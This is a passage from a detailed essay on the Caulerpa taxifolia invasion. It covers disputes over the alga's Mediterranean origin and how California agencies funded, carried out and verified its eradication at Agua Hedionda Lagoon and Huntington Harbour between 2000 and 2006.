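The wild parent population is still uncertain too. Moreton Bay is the best candidate, but Grewe and colleagues tested 518 plants with more sensitive markers in 2008 and found none in Australia with the Mediterranean profile. The hobbyist's supplier imported mostly from Indonesia and the Philippines, which fits poorly with a Queensland origin unless an Australian shipment was among the exceptions. The escape at Monaco also does not account for all the *C. taxifolia* in the Mediterranean. Grant argues that there were at least three separate sources, because plants from Tunisia and Turkey have different genetic types.

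### Did anyone need the answer before acting?

The alga's origin determined who was to blame, and so who might have to pay. It also affected forecasts of its spread. A newly introduced clone spreading from one point might continue until it ran out of suitable seabed, but it could also be stopped at its source. A species that had lived in the eastern Mediterranean since 1939 and was slowly moving west looked less alarming but much harder to stop. According to Farrar, the paper in the French Academy's journal supported the view that the threat was smaller than Meinesz had said.

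A careful official could have defended waiting on those grounds. If the alga was a migrant, clearing it from Monaco would have achieved nothing, because warmer water would have kept bringing more. Clearing a hectare by hand would also have taken thousands of hours of diving. Even if Meinesz was right, that work would have been wasted while the museum's outflow kept releasing fragments, and the authorities could hardly force the museum to change its plumbing on a suspicion. Specialists also disagreed in print, and a ministry is badly placed to judge between botanists.

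But waiting was expensive, as a rough calculation shows. Clearing the patch at once costs *C*, whether or not the alga escaped. If the probability of an escape is *p* and the area multiplies by *g* each year, waiting a year and then clearing only if the alga proves to be an escape costs *p* × *g* × *C* on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if *p* is less than 1/*g*. The known area tripled between 1989 and 1990, so an official would have needed to put the chance of an escape below one in three to save money by waiting. At the average growth rate since 1984, about sixfold a year, the threshold falls to one in six. Estimates that low were unreasonable for an alga growing directly beneath a building that kept it in tanks.

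The calculation assumes that clearing would have worked, which is doubtful for a hectare reaching down to 35 metres. But if the job was too big for the available divers, knowing the alga's origin would not have changed that. The calculation is also biased in favour of waiting, because it allows one year for an answer that took nine and ignores new colonies elsewhere. Grant argues that the enzyme method could have identified the likely source when the invasion was discovered. That is optimistic about identifying Australia, since someone would have had to think of sampling Moreton Bay, but comparing the alga with *C. mexicana* would have been much easier.

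Filtering the museum's outflow or removing one decorative plant from its tanks was sensible if there was any real chance of a leak, even without proof that the museum was to blame. Here the dispute over blame probably did harm, because a precaution could look like a confession. The museum's divers knew the site, but its managers had little reason to lend them to a campaign that began by accusing the museum.

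There is less evidence that uncertainty about the origin held back the French government. The *C. mexicana* paper cannot explain inaction in 1990, because it appeared in 1995. By then the alga already covered 1,000 to 2,000 hectares, according to *Spread of the green alga Caulerpa taxifolia (Caulerpales, Chlorophyta) in the Mediterranean* (Boudouresque and colleagues, 1995). Ministers approved their national plan in April 1998, six months before Jousson's first DNA results appeared. GIS Posidonie's list of the plan's aims does not include finding out where the alga had come from. The replies to deputies likewise focused on unproven harm and the lack of a working method. The dispute gave people a reason to discount Meinesz's warnings, but the government would probably have been slow without it.

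Nobody established who released the alga in California or exactly how. The National Marine Fisheries Service names aquarium releases as the most likely source, either straight into the water or through a storm drain. Treatment at Carlsbad began months before Jousson's team published the genetic match. Unlike officials in Nice and Monaco in 1989, the Californians already knew the alga was a threat. Anderson explains in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* that its fifteen-year spread through the Mediterranean had put it on the federal list of noxious weeds in 1999, and that awareness of the threat made it much easier to agree on eradication.

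## How did California begin treatment within 17 days?

On 12 June 2000, divers were surveying eelgrass in Agua Hedionda, a lagoon of about 150 hectares at Carlsbad, north of San Diego. They worked for Merkel & Associates, a marine biology firm that was replanting eelgrass there for a power company to make up for dredging. In the innermost of the lagoon's three basins, they found a mat of unfamiliar seaweed about 35 centimetres high. It had killed a patch of eelgrass roughly 9 metres by 18.

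A diver took some of it to the biologist Rachel Woodfield, "the algae person in the office", as she told Wong (2000) in *Invasive European algae threatens Pacific Coast*. Woodfield had heard about the Mediterranean invasion and suspected *Caulerpa* at once. The firm alerted the state's Department of Food and Agriculture and sent a specimen to Paul Silva, a seaweed taxonomist at Berkeley. Silva told Raloff, in *Ultimate Sea Weed Loose in America*, that he knew at one look it was a weed. Anderson, a weed scientist at the US Department of Agriculture who took part in the response, says these first steps took between 24 and 72 hours.

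It was lucky that the sample reached someone who could guess what it was, but the divers' presence was only partly luck. Eelgrass is a protected plant and the company had to replace what it damaged, so a rule written for another purpose had put trained observers on that seabed fairly often.

Nobody knows how long the alga had been growing in the lagoon before it was found. *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California* (Woodfield and Merkel, 2004) estimates that it covered 1,076 square metres across the lagoon that summer. Starting from one square metre and growing sixfold a year, the average at Monaco before 1989, it would have needed almost four years to reach that size. It may have been there for a much shorter time, since someone could have emptied a whole tank of it into the water. California responded quickly once the alga was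 found, but may not have been especially quick to notice it.

### What was already in place

Late in 1998 more than 100 scientists petitioned the federal government to ban the aquarium strain. Andrew Cohen, who ran a programme on biological invasions at the San Francisco Estuary Institute, drafted the petition after hearing about the damage in the Mediterranean. American law let people import most organisms unless they were on a banned list, and the petition also asked for the much larger change of admitting only organisms on a safe list. The government did not change its import rules, but it put the strain on the federal noxious weed list in a notice dated 16 March 1999. Raloff describes the speed of the listing as a record.

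The Aquatic Nuisance Species Task Force, which coordinates federal work on invasive aquatic species, had also reviewed the threat in 1998. It set up a group on the alga in December 1999, according to the Caulerpa Working Group. The group's draft prevention plan appeared online only one day after officials announced the find at Carlsbad, but by then a small circle of specialists knew the alga and each other. Meinesz's *Killer Algae* had also come out in English the year before. Anderson thinks this awareness saved weeks or months.

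The listing did little to keep the alga out. It banned imports and transport between states, but Californians could still legally sell and keep the alga within the state. The listing helped in June 2000 because it had already established that the plant was a pest and who was responsible for the first response. Susan Williams, a marine ecologist at the University of California, Davis, explains this in a chapter of the proceedings edited by Williams and Grosholz (a different Williams). The federal Department of Agriculture took the lead and delegated local authority to its Californian counterpart.

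California's agricultural agencies had also spent about 25 years eradicating *Hydrilla verticillata*, a freshwater weed that chokes canals and lakes. Some of those infestations were much larger than the one at Carlsbad. Staff who had worked on *Hydrilla* believed that eradication was possible if it started immediately and nobody gave up halfway. They also warned that money would become harder to find as the weed became rarer.

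California had responded more slowly to northern pike, a predatory fish that appeared in Lake Davis in the early 1990s. The Department of Fish and Game poisoned the lake in 1997 despite bitter local opposition and paid more than nine million dollars in settlements, but pike were still there several years later. The department included residents and other affected groups in the planning only in 1999, nearly four years after its scientists had understood the threat. The response at Carlsbad therefore owed a good deal to the species and people involved there, and the officials had a recent example of a poor response.

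### Deciding to eradicate

State and federal agencies met on 15 June and again on 18 June, a Sunday. Anderson's chronology places the decision to eradicate at these meetings, within six days of the discovery. Algae specialists joined the later discussions, and several officials visited the lagoon.

None of the participants could show that eradication would work. No one in the United States had ever eradicated a marine alga, and the news from the Mediterranean was discouraging. James Carlton, a marine scientist and an early visitor to the Californian sites, later told the Los Angeles Times (*Biologists Score Rare Victory Under the Sea*) that "we used to say it was impossible to do these things". Participants asked whether the alga might already be growing unseen along the open coast, in which case clearing the lagoon would achieve little. They also had to ask who owned the lagoon.

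The Californians probably didn't know of an encouraging precedent when they made their decision. In 1996 and 1997 a Croatian team cleared about 1,300 square metres of the alga from the harbour at Malinska, slightly more than the Carlsbad infestation, although it grew back in other colonies nearby. The team described this work in San Diego in 2002. Susan Williams complained that most European work on control had reached the United States as anecdote or in hard-to-obtain symposium volumes.

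The site itself gave them a better reason for confidence. The known patches were small and grew in sheltered water almost a mile from the sea. Cohen, who had joined the response, told Raloff that "almost everything is breaking our way". This was luck. On an exposed coast, the agencies would have had a much worse chance against the same alga, even with the same law and experts.

With the aim settled, the group spent the second week choosing a method. It considered dredging, pulling the alga up by hand, and draining the basin behind temporary dams. Meanwhile, Woodfield's team tested herbicides on the alga in small containers. Most had no visible effect, but household bleach worked. The group decided to cover the colonies with plastic sheets and put chlorine underneath.

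### Treating seaweed as an oil spill

The response also needed money and permits, which normally take longer than 17 days to get. The San Diego Regional Water Quality Control Board, a state agency that regulates local water pollution, solved much of this problem by treating the invasion like an oil spill.

California Water Boards' *Eradication of Destructive, Invasive, Non-native Seaweed Announced* explains that the alga counted as a discharge of waste because it probably came from a dumped aquarium. It was a "living pollutant" that could damage coastal waters as badly as a chemical, and for as long. Protecting the lagoon from ordinary pollution would also be pointless if *Caulerpa* took it over. Anderson adds that comparing the alga with oil understates the urgency, because oil does not reproduce.

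The classification gave the response access to a fund for cleaning up spills, and about $100,000 became available almost immediately. Anderson credits the idea to an environmental specialist at the board, apparently Greig Peters, whom he thanks by name elsewhere in the article. The fund had been set up to prepare for a different kind of accident, and nobody had planned to use it against a seaweed, so it was arguably luck that the specialist thought of it.

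The rest of the roughly $200,000 in start-up money came from Cabrillo Power, which ran the plant and drew its cooling water from the lagoon. California Water Boards credits the company with the initial funding, so its money may have arrived first. Wong reported in August that the lagoon's owner was paying for the removal and hoped the federal government would reimburse it. The total was small, but it didn't require a research proposal and was more than the French environment ministry itself contributed to *Caulerpa* research between 1992 and 1997.

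The classification also helped with permits. The board could issue the permits it controlled, and the state's pesticide regulators gave high priority to the request to use chlorine. The only products with federal approval for killing marine algae were paints that keep boat hulls clean, so the regulators allowed the chlorine under a research authorisation.

The board's staff persuaded the people who held the emergency fund that the alga was a pollutant, but other officials resisted the idea that a living organism could be one, and neither infested site was ever put on California's official list of waters impaired by pollution. Listing normally leads to a formal calculation of how much of the pollutant the water can tolerate, which can take years. California Water Boards thinks that waiting for either step would probably have let the alga spread within the lagoon and perhaps beyond it, and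 might have made eradication impossible.

Money later came from many sources. California Water Boards lists sums that add up to about $8.7 million, including money for public education and research on methods for the open coast. The State Water Resources Control Board provided half, nearly $4.4 million. Cabrillo Power contributed only about $282,000, or 3%, but it paid early, when very few others could.

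### What began on 29 June

Anderson dates the first treatment to 29 June, 17 days after the find. NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in a database of marine invaders, gives the same interval, citing a 2004 paper by Susan Williams and colleagues. Reports from that summer suggest a more gradual start. In mid-July Raloff wrote that Woodfield was still testing chemicals on buckets of the alga and that full-scale work might begin within a few weeks. On 4 August Wong wrote that Woodfield was building the chambers that would hold the chlorine.

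The permit record also suggests a gradual start. *Commission Determination of Conformity with the Coastal Act* (Douglas, Kooser and colleagues, 2002) reports that the California Coastal Commission, which regulates construction and dumping along the shore, issued its emergency permit on 7 August, 39 days after the first treatment. The agencies did not ask for a general ruling on their past and future work until July 2002.

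Most likely, the crew covered and treated some of the largest colonies at the end of June, while still working out the method, and extended the work over the rest of the summer. Divers kept finding more of the alga. Raloff counted ten known patches in July, and a later Science News report, *Death for the killer seaweed*, mentions several dozen. Susan Williams says treating all the known patches for the first time took more than six months.

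The 17 days therefore measure only the time to first action, and treating the whole infestation took far longer. Excluding the time needed to identify the alga, the response delay was about two weeks. If the June date is unreliable, counting from the find to the August permit still gives only eight weeks. France took three and a half years just to ban the alga's sale.

A second Californian infestation was found on 27 July in Huntington Harbour, Orange County, after press coverage of the first. The same experts were available and already had a method. Anderson says treatment there also began in July, which would mean within four days. But *Algae attack averted* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2000) reported that scientists were still waiting for funding to be approved before they could treat the second site. A different water board was responsible for Huntington Harbour, and it eventually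 provided emergency funds. If the newspaper was right, knowing how to treat the algae was not enough to start treatment within days. Carlsbad also had a company ready to pay and a contractor whose divers were already in the lagoon.

### A team without authority

In June, the agencies and private bodies formed the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team (SCCAT). The team's *Eradication Program at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* lists federal and state agencies as members, along with the Carlsbad police, Cabrillo Power, Merkel & Associates and a local charity, the Agua Hedionda Lagoon Foundation. Five agencies formed the steering committee, and the team met every month for years.

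SCCAT had no formal jurisdiction and could not hold money, so funders paid the contractor directly or sent the money through the lagoon foundation. Accounts differ on who led it. Susan Williams describes leadership passing from the agricultural agencies to the San Diego water board, and Anderson's chart shows the board as chair. Douglas and colleagues name Robert Hoffman of the National Marine Fisheries Service as leader.

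Anderson called the lack of a clear lead agency the one major weakness in how the United States responds to invasions, though he also thought it had forced SCCAT to be flexible. France had much the same problem, so divided responsibility alone cannot explain the French delay. The Californians agreed on a goal in the first week, and several of them could spend money without waiting for the others, while in France each ministry could wait for another to act.

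The hardest negotiations were with people who used the lagoon. The inner basin was popular for fishing, water-skiing and wakeboarding, and a business there rented out jet skis. Boats could spread the alga, and they endangered divers working in murky water. Officials closed the infested parts at once. Some members of SCCAT wanted to close the whole inner basin, which would have shut the rental business and angered shoreline homeowners.

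It took two years to reach a stable agreement. In June 2002 SCCAT, the users' representatives and the City of Carlsbad adopted a plan that banned anchoring and fishing throughout the inner basin, limited boat wakes to 30 centimetres, and kept unauthorised boats out of most of the worst-affected cove. In return, the users could keep using the rest of the basin, and SCCAT promised to review the restrictions regularly. People could find out where the divers were working from signs and a recorded telephone message. Anderson later wrote that SCCAT should have held public workshops sooner.

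The city could make these rules under its own code. The state's boating department did not have to restrict boats at Fish and Game's request until 26 September 2002, when the governor signed a law requiring it. Divers had found the last of the alga in Agua Hedionda fifteen days earlier, so if SCCAT had waited for clear legal authority over boats, it would have acted too late.

A ban on the trade also came after the emergency. On 23 July 2001 the City of San Diego banned the sale and possession of every species of *Caulerpa*, with a fine of $250, according to Woodfield's *Noxious Seaweed Found in Southern California Coastal Waters*. The state followed in September with a law covering only nine species, some with invasive records and others that simply looked like *C. taxifolia*.

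A survey in the conference proceedings suggests why California needed the ban and why it was hard to enforce. Between November 2000 and August 2001, Frisch and Murray visited 50 saltwater aquarium shops in southern California and found *Caulerpa* on sale in 26 of them. Five sold what appeared to be the Mediterranean form of *C. taxifolia*, more than a year after the federal listing. The state law left out two species that closely resemble banned ones, and nearly every shop sold "live rock", pieces of reef or rubble that can carry scraps of the alga unnoticed. Susan Williams thought there was enough evidence to ban the whole genus.

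### The case for studying it first

Some scientists thought the agencies were moving too fast. Specialists in algae wanted to see how the plant behaved in Californian waters, which nobody had observed before. Others doubted that eradication was possible and thought the time would be better spent on research. In 2000 *Nature* published a report by Dalton headlined "Researchers criticize response to killer algae". Anderson thought such coverage was highly selective and focused on controversy when SCCAT was making real progress. He was defending his own project, but he also called the doubts about whether eradication could work legitimate and important.

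Susan Williams made a more careful case. She wanted experiments to run alongside the eradication, without delaying it, to find out how much chlorine kills the alga, what else the treatment kills, and where the alga could survive if it escaped. She also thought the European evidence of ecological harm was weaker than people assumed and might not stand up in an American court. Because treating every known patch took more than six months, she saw no compelling reason why researchers could not have used the untreated ones in the meantime.

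The agricultural agencies disagreed. They had found that research could interfere with eradication and compete with it for money. They also feared that the public would see scientists studying the weed and conclude it could not be so dangerous.

Williams was right that much of this research would have taken little time. Testing chlorine, for instance, needs only some cuttings and a tank. But her proposed field experiments on ecological effects needed living patches in the lagoon, and the longer a patch stayed there, the more time it had to shed fragments. The French had accepted that risk, and the alga had spread. California Sea Grant, a research funding programme, reports that Williams eventually did some of the research, studying how the alga responds to cold water, and gave SCCAT her data.

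Doubts about success lasted well beyond the first summer. The Department of Fish and Game asked for an outside review, and a panel of eleven experts met in San Diego immediately after an international conference on the alga, held on 31 January and 1 February 2002. (These dates come from the proceedings. Anderson's article gives January 2001 in one passage and January 2002 in another.) Six panel members put the chance of eradication below 50%, and the other five put it at around 80%. The panel made 17 recommendations, including that the state should name a lead agency and stay able to respond to any new find within 30 days.

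By then the alga had been under treatment for a year and a half and its area had fallen steeply, so a similar panel in June 2000 would probably have been even more pessimistic. The eventual success does not prove the six members wrong, because events with a 40% chance happen often. But the attempt was not a mistake even if their estimate was right. An attempt that costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p* is worth making when success would prevent losses greater than *C*/*p*. At the final cost of about $7 million and a 40% chance, that threshold is $17.5 million. Nobody had a reliable figure for what the alga would cost California if it spread along the coast, but permanent containment at the early rate of more than a million dollars a year would have passed that total within two decades.

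### Anderson's model and the "pest alarm"

Anderson used the episode to propose a general model for responding quickly to invasive species. He thought a response needs people who know the species' biology, people who know the site and its stakeholders, and people who have carried out eradications. They have to work together from the start, because each group will make mistakes that the others could have prevented. For example, an expert on algae may not know who can close a lagoon, and a weed-control crew may not know that a torn frond can regrow. He wanted the effort run locally, and he wanted several state and federal agencies to hold at least $500,000 each for emergencies, with agreements on how to share it.

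Anderson also proposed a rehearsal called a "pest alarm". Officials would choose three to five species likely to arrive next, imagine that a diver has just reported one of them, and start a clock. They would then work out who calls whom, which experts are free, who owns the site, who has the authority to act, where the money will come from and who will talk to the press. They would record any gaps in an operating manual, and a named team would be ready to act within days of a real report. He estimated the cost at about $5,000 per species.

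He had little evidence that the model would work elsewhere. He drew it mainly from three successes in one state (*Caulerpa*, *Hydrilla* and a worm that had infested farmed abalone) and from the failure at Lake Davis, and he reported no trial of the drill. Cohen was more cautious, telling Wong that Carlsbad had a good chance "only because the circumstances were so special". A drill cannot ensure that the next invader appears in a sheltered lagoon where divers will see it. But it could have made the response at Carlsbad depend less on luck, such as an official happening to think of the oil-spill fund. At $5,000 a species, a drill would pay for itself even if it saved only a little time.

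## How was the alga killed, and how did anyone know it was gone?

The crew at Carlsbad had to kill the alga without scattering fragments, which ruled out most of the obvious methods.

### Choosing bleach

Douglas and colleagues report that divers could pull up much of the alga by hand, but it broke wherever its rhizoids gripped the mud or had tangled with eelgrass roots. The crew also tested two suction dredges on eelgrass outside the infested area. The weaker one clogged and blew debris back into the water, which in the infested area would have spread fragments of the alga. The stronger one still missed some debris. Dredging could have produced about 11,000 gallons (roughly 42,000 litres) of muddy water a minute, and the crew would have had to filter out every living fragment before returning the water to the lagoon. Anderson adds that the dredge stirred up so much silt that divers soon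 couldn't see.

Suction had partly worked at Malinska. In the proceedings edited by Williams and Grosholz, the Croatian team describes pumping up the alga with ten centimetres of mud and sieving the mixture. Anderson gives no separate reason for rejecting the idea of draining the basin, but this would presumably have killed much of the eelgrass that everyone wanted to save.

That left poison, and in the container tests Woodfield's team had tried diquat, endothal, fluridone and a copper compound, all made for freshwater weeds. Only household bleach, a 5% solution of sodium hypochlorite, visibly harmed the alga within a few hours. The tissue lost its colour and eventually fell apart. A test that short favours fast poisons, but the slower ones seem to have been given time to work as well. In August, Woodfield told Wong, for *Invasive European algae threatens Pacific Coast*, that she had tried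 herbicides, algicides and darkness, and that after more than a month the alga was "doing great". Copper also leaves a residue that poisons invertebrates, whereas chlorine breaks down quickly in muddy water.

### Treating a colony

For a large colony, divers set a frame of PVC pipe over the alga and covered it with black PVC sheeting. They sealed the edges to the seabed with bags of gravel, enclosing a margin of clean seabed in case the alga had spread past its visible edge. The largest sheets covered 500 square metres and the smallest about one.

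The divers then pumped liquid chlorine through capped ports in the sheet. The stock solution was about 12% according to Anderson, and the injected solution was 5% according to SCCAT. Mud and dying tissue use up chlorine, so the divers repeated the dose until some chlorine remained after 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Battle Algae Invader* describes a vent at the top of the sheet for gas from the alga's photosynthesis, which might otherwise have inflated the sheet and uncovered the patch. *Use of Sediment Bioassays to Verify Efficacy of Caulerpa taxifolia Eradication Treatments* (Anderson, Tan and colleagues, 2005) reports that the visible parts of the alga turned white within two to seven days.

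In 2001 the crew switched to solid chlorine tablets about 2.5 centimetres across, much like those used in swimming pools. For a small colony, divers laid a few tablets on the seabed and covered them with a weighted sheet, without a frame. The tablets took about 30 days to dissolve, and divers found them much easier to handle than hoses and liquid bleach.

Sources differ on how thick the sheeting was. Anderson gives 20 mil (thousandths of an inch), or about half a millimetre, for the framed sheets in use from the summer of 2000. SCCAT gives 35 mil, or nearly 0.9 millimetres, on a web page written after the switch to tablets. The crew therefore probably started with the thinner sheeting and moved to the thicker later, though I have found no record of when.

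At Huntington Harbour, the alga grew mostly as hundreds of small, scattered plants in two artificial ponds. The crew used tablets and unframed sheets on patches but pulled up single plants by hand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Battle to Stop Spread of Exotic Seaweed*, the divers dug at least ten centimetres below the rhizoids and marked each spot with a yellow flag. Hand removal was too risky for a dense mat tangled in eelgrass, but less risky for a single plant in a pond without eelgrass.

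The California Coastal Commission's *Staff Report* (2001), in the permit file for the harbour, indicates that treatment there began in the winter of 2000 and finished in April 2001, with a first emergency permit on 6 October. Anderson's date of July 2000 is therefore probably wrong, and the newspaper that described scientists waiting for money was probably right. The file also shows that the state authorised chlorine on 13 July 2000, two weeks after the reported first treatment at Carlsbad. Unless there was an earlier authorisation, the work on 29 June may have been limited to covering colonies or running small trials. Anderson and colleagues date the covering and chlorine treatment from July.

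The crew left the sheets down after the chlorine had gone. If any rhizoids survived in the mud, they would get no light, and any fragments would stay trapped.

### What the surveys found

The table gives the area of the colonies, not the affected area. The figures come from Woodfield and Merkel and from the Society for Ecological Restoration's *Eradication of the Invasive Seaweed Caulerpa Taxifolia from Agua Hedionda Lagoon*.

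| Survey | Agua Hedionda Lagoon | Huntington Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2000 | 1,047 m² | Not measured |
| Spring and summer 2001 | 308 m² | No figure |
| Autumn 2001 | 33.6 m² | 9.9 m² |
| Winter 2001–02 | 2.7 m² | 1.2 m² |
| Spring 2002 | 0.5 m² | 1.3 m² |
| Summer 2002 | 0.4 m² | 0.5 m² |
| Autumn 2002 | None | 0.5 m² |
| 2003 to 2005 | None | None |

The first figure for the lagoon slightly revises the 1,076 square metres in Woodfield and Merkel's earlier report. The 308 square metres found in 2001 were either alga that the first searches had missed or new growth. Divers found the last piece in the lagoon on 11 September 2002 and the last in the harbour that November.

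The affected areas were far larger. In the lagoon, the colonies were scattered over 42.3 hectares of the inner basin and covered only about a quarter of one percent of it. The affected area may have been smaller than that, because divers never found the alga in the basin's eastern part. In the harbour, the Society for Ecological Restoration gives an affected area of 1.1 hectares, and the California Coastal Commission about three acres (1.2 hectares), most of it in the eastern pond. The plants there were too small and scattered for anyone to measure their total cover at the start. Anderson charts the lagoon by colony area and the harbour by affected area, one above the other, so a quick reader could conclude that the harbour had ten times as much alga, but Woodfield and Merkel describe the lagoon's infestation as larger.

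Each survey was slow because divers swam side by side along lines a metre apart, covering about 590 miles (950 kilometres) to search the whole lagoon once and 50 miles to search the harbour. The contractor had also tried towing divers and cameras and scanning the bottom with a laser, but none of these methods reliably found small plants in dense eelgrass. Clearing the lagoon would have been much less useful if the alga had already been growing in a nearby harbour, so crews also checked 15 other places along the southern Californian coast, using quicker methods that included sonar and towed video.

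### Was anything still alive in the mud?

The whitened fronds didn't prove that the whole plant was dead. Robert Hoffman of the National Marine Fisheries Service told Science News early on that the rootlike parts might survive under the fine sediment, and his team was considering a second treatment with vinegar. But lifting a sheet to check could have released any alga still alive under it.

Anderson and colleagues therefore tested the mud in a laboratory. In December 2001 they picked twelve of the largest and densest covered colonies, three at random from each of four treatment seasons. At each colony, divers pushed 10-centimetre-wide plastic tubes 20 centimetres into the mud, taking two cores from the middle and two from near the edges. They took 20 more cores from the biggest colony, which was probably the oldest. The labels on the cores did not show how or when the site had been treated,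 so that information could not bias the people watching for regrowth.

To check that any surviving alga would grow in their tanks, the researchers also took 16 control cores from clean parts of the lagoon and planted them with live cuttings descended from the Carlsbad alga. They kept all 72 cores in artificial seawater at about 18 °C, with 14 hours of light a day.

After 76 days, nothing had grown from the treated mud, and the researchers found no trace of the alga when they sieved it. In the controls, cuttings with a frond grew one to two centimetres a day. A second batch of 20 cores, taken in August 2002 and watched for 108 days, also produced no alga. Its controls were less convincing. Only one of the five grew at first. After the researchers replanted the other four, two grew and two stayed green but did not get longer.

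The first batch had a more serious weakness. Some of its control cuttings had a stolon and rhizoids but no frond, as a survivor in the mud most likely would have. Only one core planted with these cuttings produced new growth. The test was therefore poor at detecting the buried remnants that worried Hoffman, although it detected healthy plants well. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that such remnants seldom recover even in good conditions.

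The sample was also small, since the cores from under the sheets covered little more than half a square metre in total. When none of *n* independent samples contains something, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With about 70 cores, living alga could have remained in up to 4% of core-sized spots. The cores made it very unlikely that the treatment had failed widely, but they could not show that every piece was dead.

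Better evidence came from the lagoon itself. In April 2002 the contractor cut round openings in selected sheets and monitored the exposed mud. Woodfield and Merkel report no regrowth in any of the openings over the next three and a half years. The openings exposed only part of the treated seabed, but any alga surviving there would have had light, natural seawater and several summers to grow.

Nobody knows how much the chlorine contributed. Some of the cores came from colonies that the crew had covered without adding chlorine, and nothing grew in those either. Woodfield's samples had survived a month of darkness in 2000, but these colonies had been covered for much longer. A well-sealed sheet might have been enough by itself if left long enough. Adding chlorine in 2000 was still sensible, because a torn or badly sealed sheet could have left living alga free to spread.

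Eelgrass did grow in the treated mud. Seedlings came up in nearly all the treated cores of the first batch, the earliest within 20 days, at a density equivalent to 125 to 400 per square metre. This surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had suggested that most eelgrass seeds sprout within a few months and few last for years. Worms, bivalves and other small animals also turned up. The seeds were good news for the lagoon, but they also show that the chlorine had not sterilised the mud, so Hoffman's concern was reasonable.

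### How do you show that a seaweed is absent?

Divers can miss a small plant in murky water or thick eelgrass, so finding none doesn't prove the alga is gone. To learn how often this happened, SCCAT had plastic imitations of the alga planted on the lagoon bed without telling the search team where.

Anderson reports that divers found between 30% and 80% of the plastic plants on a single pass, depending mainly on how clear the water was. In Woodfield and Merkel's trials of 2002 and 2003, they found 47% to 77%. Divers found larger patches much more often. Across the whole programme, they found 87% of patches half a metre wide and 89 of the 90 patches a metre wide.

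If divers find a given plant with probability *d* on each pass, and the passes are independent, then *n* passes will all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For six passes, that probability is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, at the low detection rate of 30%, and 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%, at the high rate of 80%. To be 99% sure of finding a plant, divers would need 13 passes at the low rate but only three at the high one. Woodfield and Merkel estimated that four to seven clean surveys would be enough at the rates they had measured.

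These figures are for a single plant. If ten small plants had survived, the chance that six passes at the low rate would miss at least one would be about 71%.

The surveys may also not be independent, because whatever hides a plant from one may hide it from the next. A plant may be hidden by dense eelgrass, a coating of other algae, or water that is nearly always cloudy. Suppose half the plants grow in clear spots, where divers find 80%, and half in murky ones, where they find 30%. The average rate is 55%, and someone who used only the average would expect six passes to miss 0.8% of plants. The true figure would be about 6%, seven times as many, nearly all in the murky spots. This was a real possibility at Agua Hedionda. In three of the four trials for which Woodfield and Merkel give both rates, divers found at least ten percentage points more of the plastic plants in the clearer cove than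 in the murkier water further east.

A living plant that divers missed one summer would probably be bigger by the next, and they almost never missed a patch a metre wide. SCCAT based its rule for declaring eradication on this growth. Divers had to find nothing in at least two high-growth seasons (summer and autumn), and then nothing in a third as a precaution. A single find would restart the three years. I find this more convincing than multiplying the miss rates, because a plant that escaped three years of searching would have had to stay both hidden and small.

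By the end of 2005 divers had completed seven full surveys of the lagoon since the last find, plus two of the previously infested areas. The contractor calculated a 97.71% certainty of eradication in the lagoon on the worst assumptions and 99.86% on average ones, and 99.99% for the harbour. Seven independent surveys with detection rates of about 42% and 61% would give the two lagoon figures, so the contractor probably assumed the surveys were independent. If so, the decimal places mean little. The calculation gives the chance that divers would have found a surviving plant. The chance that no plant survived also depends on how likely survival was to begin with, which the cores and the openings in the sheets helped to judge.

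### The declaration, the bill and the damage

On 12 July 2006 the agencies announced in a news release, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), that the alga was gone from both sites. Most of the sheets were probably still on the seabed, since the contractor planned to remove them from the lagoon in late summer and autumn. The contractor also set aside money for one more full survey in late 2007, to check for new introductions. California Water Boards knew of no *Caulerpa* infestation in the state at the end of 2006, though other species of the genus have turned up since.

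The most reasonable figure for the total cost of the eradication is $7 million, which both California Water Boards and the Society for Ecological Restoration give. The Southern California Wetlands Recovery Project's *Agua Hedionda Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication Program* gives $6 million, apparently for the lagoon alone. Woodfield and Merkel put the lagoon's cost at about $3.34 million up to the end of 2005, but their figure leaves out contributions from the agencies and other SCCAT members and predates the removal of the sheets. California Water Boards also lists $8.7 million in funding, but some of that went to other work.

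Much of the money went to searching. Work at the lagoon cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $0.8 million in the second. From the autumn of 2002 to the end of 2005, the contractor spent about $1.4 million more, over 40% of its total for the lagoon, mostly on searching for alga that was no longer there. Funding also became harder to get, as the *Hydrilla* staff had warned. By 2003 funds were so short that in winter and spring the contractor searched only the previously infested areas.

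According to the California Coastal Commission, the treatment killed everything directly under the sheets, although the animals in the cores suggest that some life in the mud survived or soon returned. By late 2002 the sheets, bags and ropes covered 2.3 acres of the lagoon and 2.1 acres of the harbour, about 1.8 hectares in all. The covered area in the lagoon was roughly nine times the area of the alga found there in 2000, because each sheet had to extend beyond the patch it covered and many patches were tiny.

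The chlorine seems to have done little harm beyond the sheets. Water samples taken just outside them never contained detectable chlorine, and in the harbour ponds many small fish called gobies burrowed under the sheets' edges. These observations come from the contractor and SCCAT, who had an interest in finding little harm, although they did take measurements.

Eelgrass was the most valuable thing at risk. Douglas and colleagues estimated that the lagoon lost far less of it than the 2.3 acres covered, though nobody had measured the loss exactly. At the San Diego conference in 2002, Olsen and colleagues warned that if the lagoon's eelgrass was an old clone with little genetic variety, it might recover poorly from aggressive treatment. The seedlings in the cores were encouraging, and some eelgrass had already taken root in the silt on top of the sheets, but removing the sheets would kill anything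 that had settled there. Woodfield and Merkel believe that heavy winter rain and a red tide (a dense bloom of microscopic algae) in 2005 greatly reduced the lagoon's eelgrass, which also made recovery harder to judge.

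## How much harm did the Mediterranean invasion do, and why did it shrink?

Divers at Agua Hedionda measured every colony they found. The Mediterranean coast had far too many colonies for that, so most published figures give the affected area, which includes bare seabed. The area the alga had overgrown, called the cover, was much smaller, and a good part of the dispute about harm stems from that difference.

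### Affected area and cover

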